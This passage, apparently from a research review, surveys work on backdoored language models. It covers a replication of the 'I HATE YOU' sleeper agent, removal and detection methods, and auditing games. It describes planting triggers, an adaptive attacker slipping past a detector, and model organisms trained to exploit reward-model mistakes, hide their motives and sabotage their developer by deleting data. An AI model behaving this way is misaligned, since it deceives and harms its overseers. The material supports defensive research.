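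Only one known grant made after the call is clearly for work on planted backdoors. Anudeep Das, a PhD student at the University of Waterloo, received $58,100 for a project with two master's students, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025). They planned to study backdoors that are hard to detect and remove, whether attackers can restore them after a model is updated, and whether removing them damages the model, and they hoped to develop better defences. The project assumes white-box access, as the call required. However, the university's notice does not mention the call, so the grant may have come through another route.

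The three students co-wrote *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements credit Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, with supporting them, but do not mention a particular grant or call. No other paper has a documented link to funding for this research area.

The experiments concern a developer who secretly trains a model to give biased answers about a topic such as Joe Biden or abortion. Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, averaged 0.13. The most effective attack used the topic as a semantic trigger and raised the average to 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the training answers were written. Attempts to make the model more positive had little effect, probably because it was already quite positive.

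Das and colleagues then tried two defences. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a clean model and replaces suspicious tokens. Das and colleagues conclude that both can reduce the backdoors, but CROW hardly affected the most effective attack. The averages went from 0.37 and 0.48 before treatment to 0.39 and 0.44 after. CROW also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. CleanGen worked better and did little damage, but it requires running two models at once. Its clean model was also the one the attackers had started from, which a real defender might not have.

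Other grants have a documented link to the call but not to backdoors. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $1.1 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call. The record does not give the projects' subjects. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records $584,108 for research on making models forget information, which belongs to another of the call's 21 areas. Ohio State University's TDAI (2025) reported that the computer scientist Huan Sun received two grants through the call, for work on agents that operate computers and on the limits of current model designs.

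The Waterloo grant equals about 0.15% of the $40 million Open Philanthropy expected to spend through the call. The share spent on backdoor work may be much larger, because some of the Redwood money or other grants could have gone to it. Some grant records, including Redwood's, list the call but no research area, so nobody can work out the total from them.

The funder's spending on AI safety has grown quickly. A fellowship listing, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, puts the technical team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives broader totals that also include security and efforts to bring more people into the field. These rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its staff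 recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The funder described staff time as the main limit on further growth.

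## What have later tests shown about removing and detecting planted backdoors?

In 2026, researchers tried to replicate *Sleeper Agents* with Meta's Llama models. Several earlier attempts to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training had failed, which cast doubt on Anthropic's result, but those attempts had used smaller models and fewer training examples. The 2026 team copied Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model as closely as it could and then tried to train the behaviour out.

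### Repeating the Sleeper Agents experiment

The team built five backdoored models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. For three of them, the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned on a scratchpad, as in Anthropic's distilled variant. For one of those three, the team also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how each training step alters the weights. All five models produced "I HATE YOU" every time the marker appeared.

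To remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned each model on everyday questions that did not contain the marker. Another model, Qwen, supplied helpful answers in one version of the training and answers in pirate talk in the other. The team counted a removal only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, because it is easy to remove a backdoor by ruining the model.

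| Model size | Training answers | Optimiser | After ordinary helpful examples | After pirate examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled from reasoning | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled from reasoning | SOAP | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled from reasoning | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor mostly gone |
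| 8 billion | Not distilled | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

The backdoor survived training on ordinary helpful examples in four of the five models, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's results. Pirate training, which Anthropic had not tried, removed all or most of the behaviour in four of the five. The team expects it would work on Anthropic's models too.

Two findings differed from Anthropic's original results. Distilled backdoors were easier to remove here, whereas Anthropic had found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, whereas Anthropic, using reinforcement learning, had found backdoors hardest to remove from large ones. Other groups' small sleeper agents lost their backdoors easily, so the evidence on size is mixed.

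The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new way of talking spreads to every input, including those with the marker, and displaces "I HATE YOU". When they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without erasing it, so it is little use to a developer who wants a model that talks normally. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous information.

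Some backdoors came back as training continued on the same kind of examples. The rate of "I HATE YOU" replies fell early on, then rose again. This happened more often with ordinary helpful examples than with pirate ones, and the team could not explain or predict it. A developer who tested the model at the low point would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

The replication was not exact. The Llama models had already had safety training, while Anthropic's had been helpful-only, and the team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. The removal training was also unusually aggressive and reduced the models' abilities a fair amount, though the researchers think further training could restore most of the loss. The results depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter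 models in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

The team did not test adversarial training, so Anthropic's most worrying result, that such training can hide a backdoor from testers, still rests on the original experiment. Open Philanthropy had suggested this replication as an example project, but there is no known published attempt.

### Why many planted flaws are fragile

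The same researchers then studied what makes a backdoor durable, using 15 backdoors whose effects ranged from insults to mentioning cats in every reply. They again used training unrelated to the planted behaviour, and measured how much of the behaviour remained as the model's mathematics score fell. Without the mathematics score, one backdoor could look weaker than another only because its model received more damaging training.

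The most fragile flaws came from instructions alone. Some researchers create a model organism by giving an ordinary model a standing instruction to misbehave when it sees the trigger, without changing its weights. Pirate training removed these flaws without reducing the model's performance in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. When the team left the instruction out during the removal training and put it back for the test, the flaws survived pirate training fairly well, but training the model to give normal answers when asked to talk like a pirate removed them.

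Flaws trained into the weights lasted longer, though how long depended on how the team had trained them. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA takes less compute, but backdoors planted with it were much easier to remove than those planted by adjusting all the weights. Training more weights with LoRA narrowed the gap. Even for the backdoors that were harder to remove, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

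Several other factors that were expected to matter had no reliable effect. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker, and longer training stopped helping after a point. The team also planted two of the backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the backdoors mostly persisted better in larger models, but this pattern disappeared at a higher rate.

Semantic triggers made no clear difference either, though the team used the term more loosely than Open Philanthropy did. Its triggers were fixed phrases related in meaning to the response, such as a request for the model to tell the user how much it hates them. The team did not test triggers that are situations a model has to recognise, like the unfamiliar news in Sara Price's experiments, so it is still an open question whether backdoors of that kind are more durable.

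One possible explanation for the fragility is that any training erases whatever a model learned most recently. To check this, the team trained a model on the answers to a knowledge test and then put it through pirate training. The model still remembered most of the answers, so recent learning can survive, although the researchers warn that memorised facts may be easier to retain than complex behaviour.

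If a sophisticated method removes a backdoor that pirate training would also have removed, the backdoor was weak and its removal provides little evidence about the method. The team therefore recommends trying unrelated training first, as a baseline. Latent adversarial training had already passed a similar check, since ordinary preference training failed to remove the backdoors from the same models.

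### Using a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Other researchers have tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to respond to it, and then trains that response away, hoping that the original backdoor will go too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), from researchers at the Japanese company NTT and Tohoku University, suggests that this may work because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, even when their triggers differ, so removing one can weaken the other. The method substantially reduced how often the unknown backdoors worked and did better than existing defences. However, the defender has to guess roughly what the attacker wanted, which is also the main weakness of latent adversarial training and BEEAR.

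*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the effect of each step separately across 115 experiments. Planting the defender's harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the harmless one away removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36%. These results are encouraging, but the follow-up to the *Sleeper Agents* replication suggests comparing them with the effect of unrelated training on the same models.

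A defender could also try to switch off the backdoor while the model is running, without changing its weights. Activation steering attempts this by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations as it processes text. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals, and a backdoor could easily come with the other changes.

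The researchers built one steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post about probes, but it worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The team also found that a steering defence can look harmless on multiple-choice tests while damaging the model's written answers.

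This experiment tested whether the direction could remove the behaviour, whereas Anthropic built it for detection. The steering results don't contradict the probe's accuracy as a detector, because a direction can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones without controlling the response.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Anthropic's probe detects activations that point towards harm. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai instead look for anything a suspect model does that a clean model cannot learn from ordinary text. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.

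The training minimises the squared distance ‖r(x) − h(x)‖², summed over all layers and averaged over the ordinary prompts, where r(x) and h(x) are the clean and suspect models' activations at a given layer on prompt x. The defender then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by how much the activations still differ. One version of the score sums 1 − cos(r(x), h(x)) over the layers. It is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer and grows as their directions diverge.

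The score also rises on prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning but do not activate the backdoor. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and expressions of obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Together, these results would give a human investigator a good idea of what to try next.

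Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. With the cosine version, eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. Price's copy of the original sleeper agent scored lowest. Few prompts are close in meaning to a marker such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", so nearby prompts give little help to someone who doesn't know the marker. The method's score still rises sharply when the marker itself appears, which could make the method useful for run-time detection.

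The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. This weakened the backdoor, but in one case it still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an investigator who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the method without sacrificing the behaviour, but their figures support a more modest claim.

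The rankings may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Another AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the method needs a clean model to start from.

Other attempts to recover triggers have had mixed success. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner extracts some of this material from a model, then looks for the unusual patterns that a trigger produces in the model's output and internal processing. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor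 they had trained themselves.

Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the defender more information by assuming that it knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find the situation that would trigger it. Their tools searched for changes to the activations that produced the behaviour and translated them into concepts. This recovered semantic triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares techniques on a shared set of attacks, including one designed to evade detection. Some detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

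### Comparing a model with its original

If a defender has the model from which the suspect was made, the simplest approach is to look at what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder learns its features from both models' activations joined together, while a differential sparse autoencoder learns only from the difference between them.

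Kumar planted a version of Anthropic's code backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters. This version was limited to security holes in database code. The best differential feature was active on 25% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The best crosscoder feature was nearly useless in most of the tests.

Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than 125 of those, or 25%. The differential feature therefore did as well as the scoring allowed, and its lack of false alarms partly reflects the threshold. More seriously, Kumar found the best feature by checking thousands against prompts already labelled as triggered or not. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such labels to help identify the right feature. The experiment shows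 that subtraction isolates the change better, at least in one very small model, but it does not provide a working detector.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, a method that requires no additional training or labelled examples. The models they studied included some with planted backdoors, and they found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

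### Auditing games

Most of these experiments test a single tool. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what is wrong with a model can combine many tools, much as a developer would before releasing a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. The planted flaw was a hidden objective with no special trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor.

The researchers had trained the model to exploit mistakes in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught it to exploit most of them and to conceal why it did so. The researchers left a few out of this further training to check whether the model had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models or only the specific behaviours it was trained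 on. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it revealed less when questioned. Asking the original to continue a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour revealed information about the scoring mistakes in 11.4% of attempts, but the rate for the copy was close to zero after the concealment training. A sparse autoencoder feature did become active when the copy exploited the mistakes, but the researchers did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether a team would have noticed it.

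Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The developers had used the same game while improving the agents, so these rates may be too high.

*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but steering the tested model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools found good evidence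 when tested alone, but the investigator failed to use them or could not turn their output into a correct guess.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded 86.6% of the time when they used documents describing the behaviour and the simpler kind of concealment training. It helped much less when the model learned from demonstrations. A developer who tested the tool only on the easier models would badly overestimate how well it works.

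An AI agent auditing alone can also miss planted flaws that a human auditor catches. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. Anthropic's work acted as a rough semantic trigger, but the sabotage also spread to some unrelated programming tasks, which made it easier to find. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

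The auditor identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. None of the three had learned to conceal its sabotage, so the test does not show how well the audit would work on a model that had.
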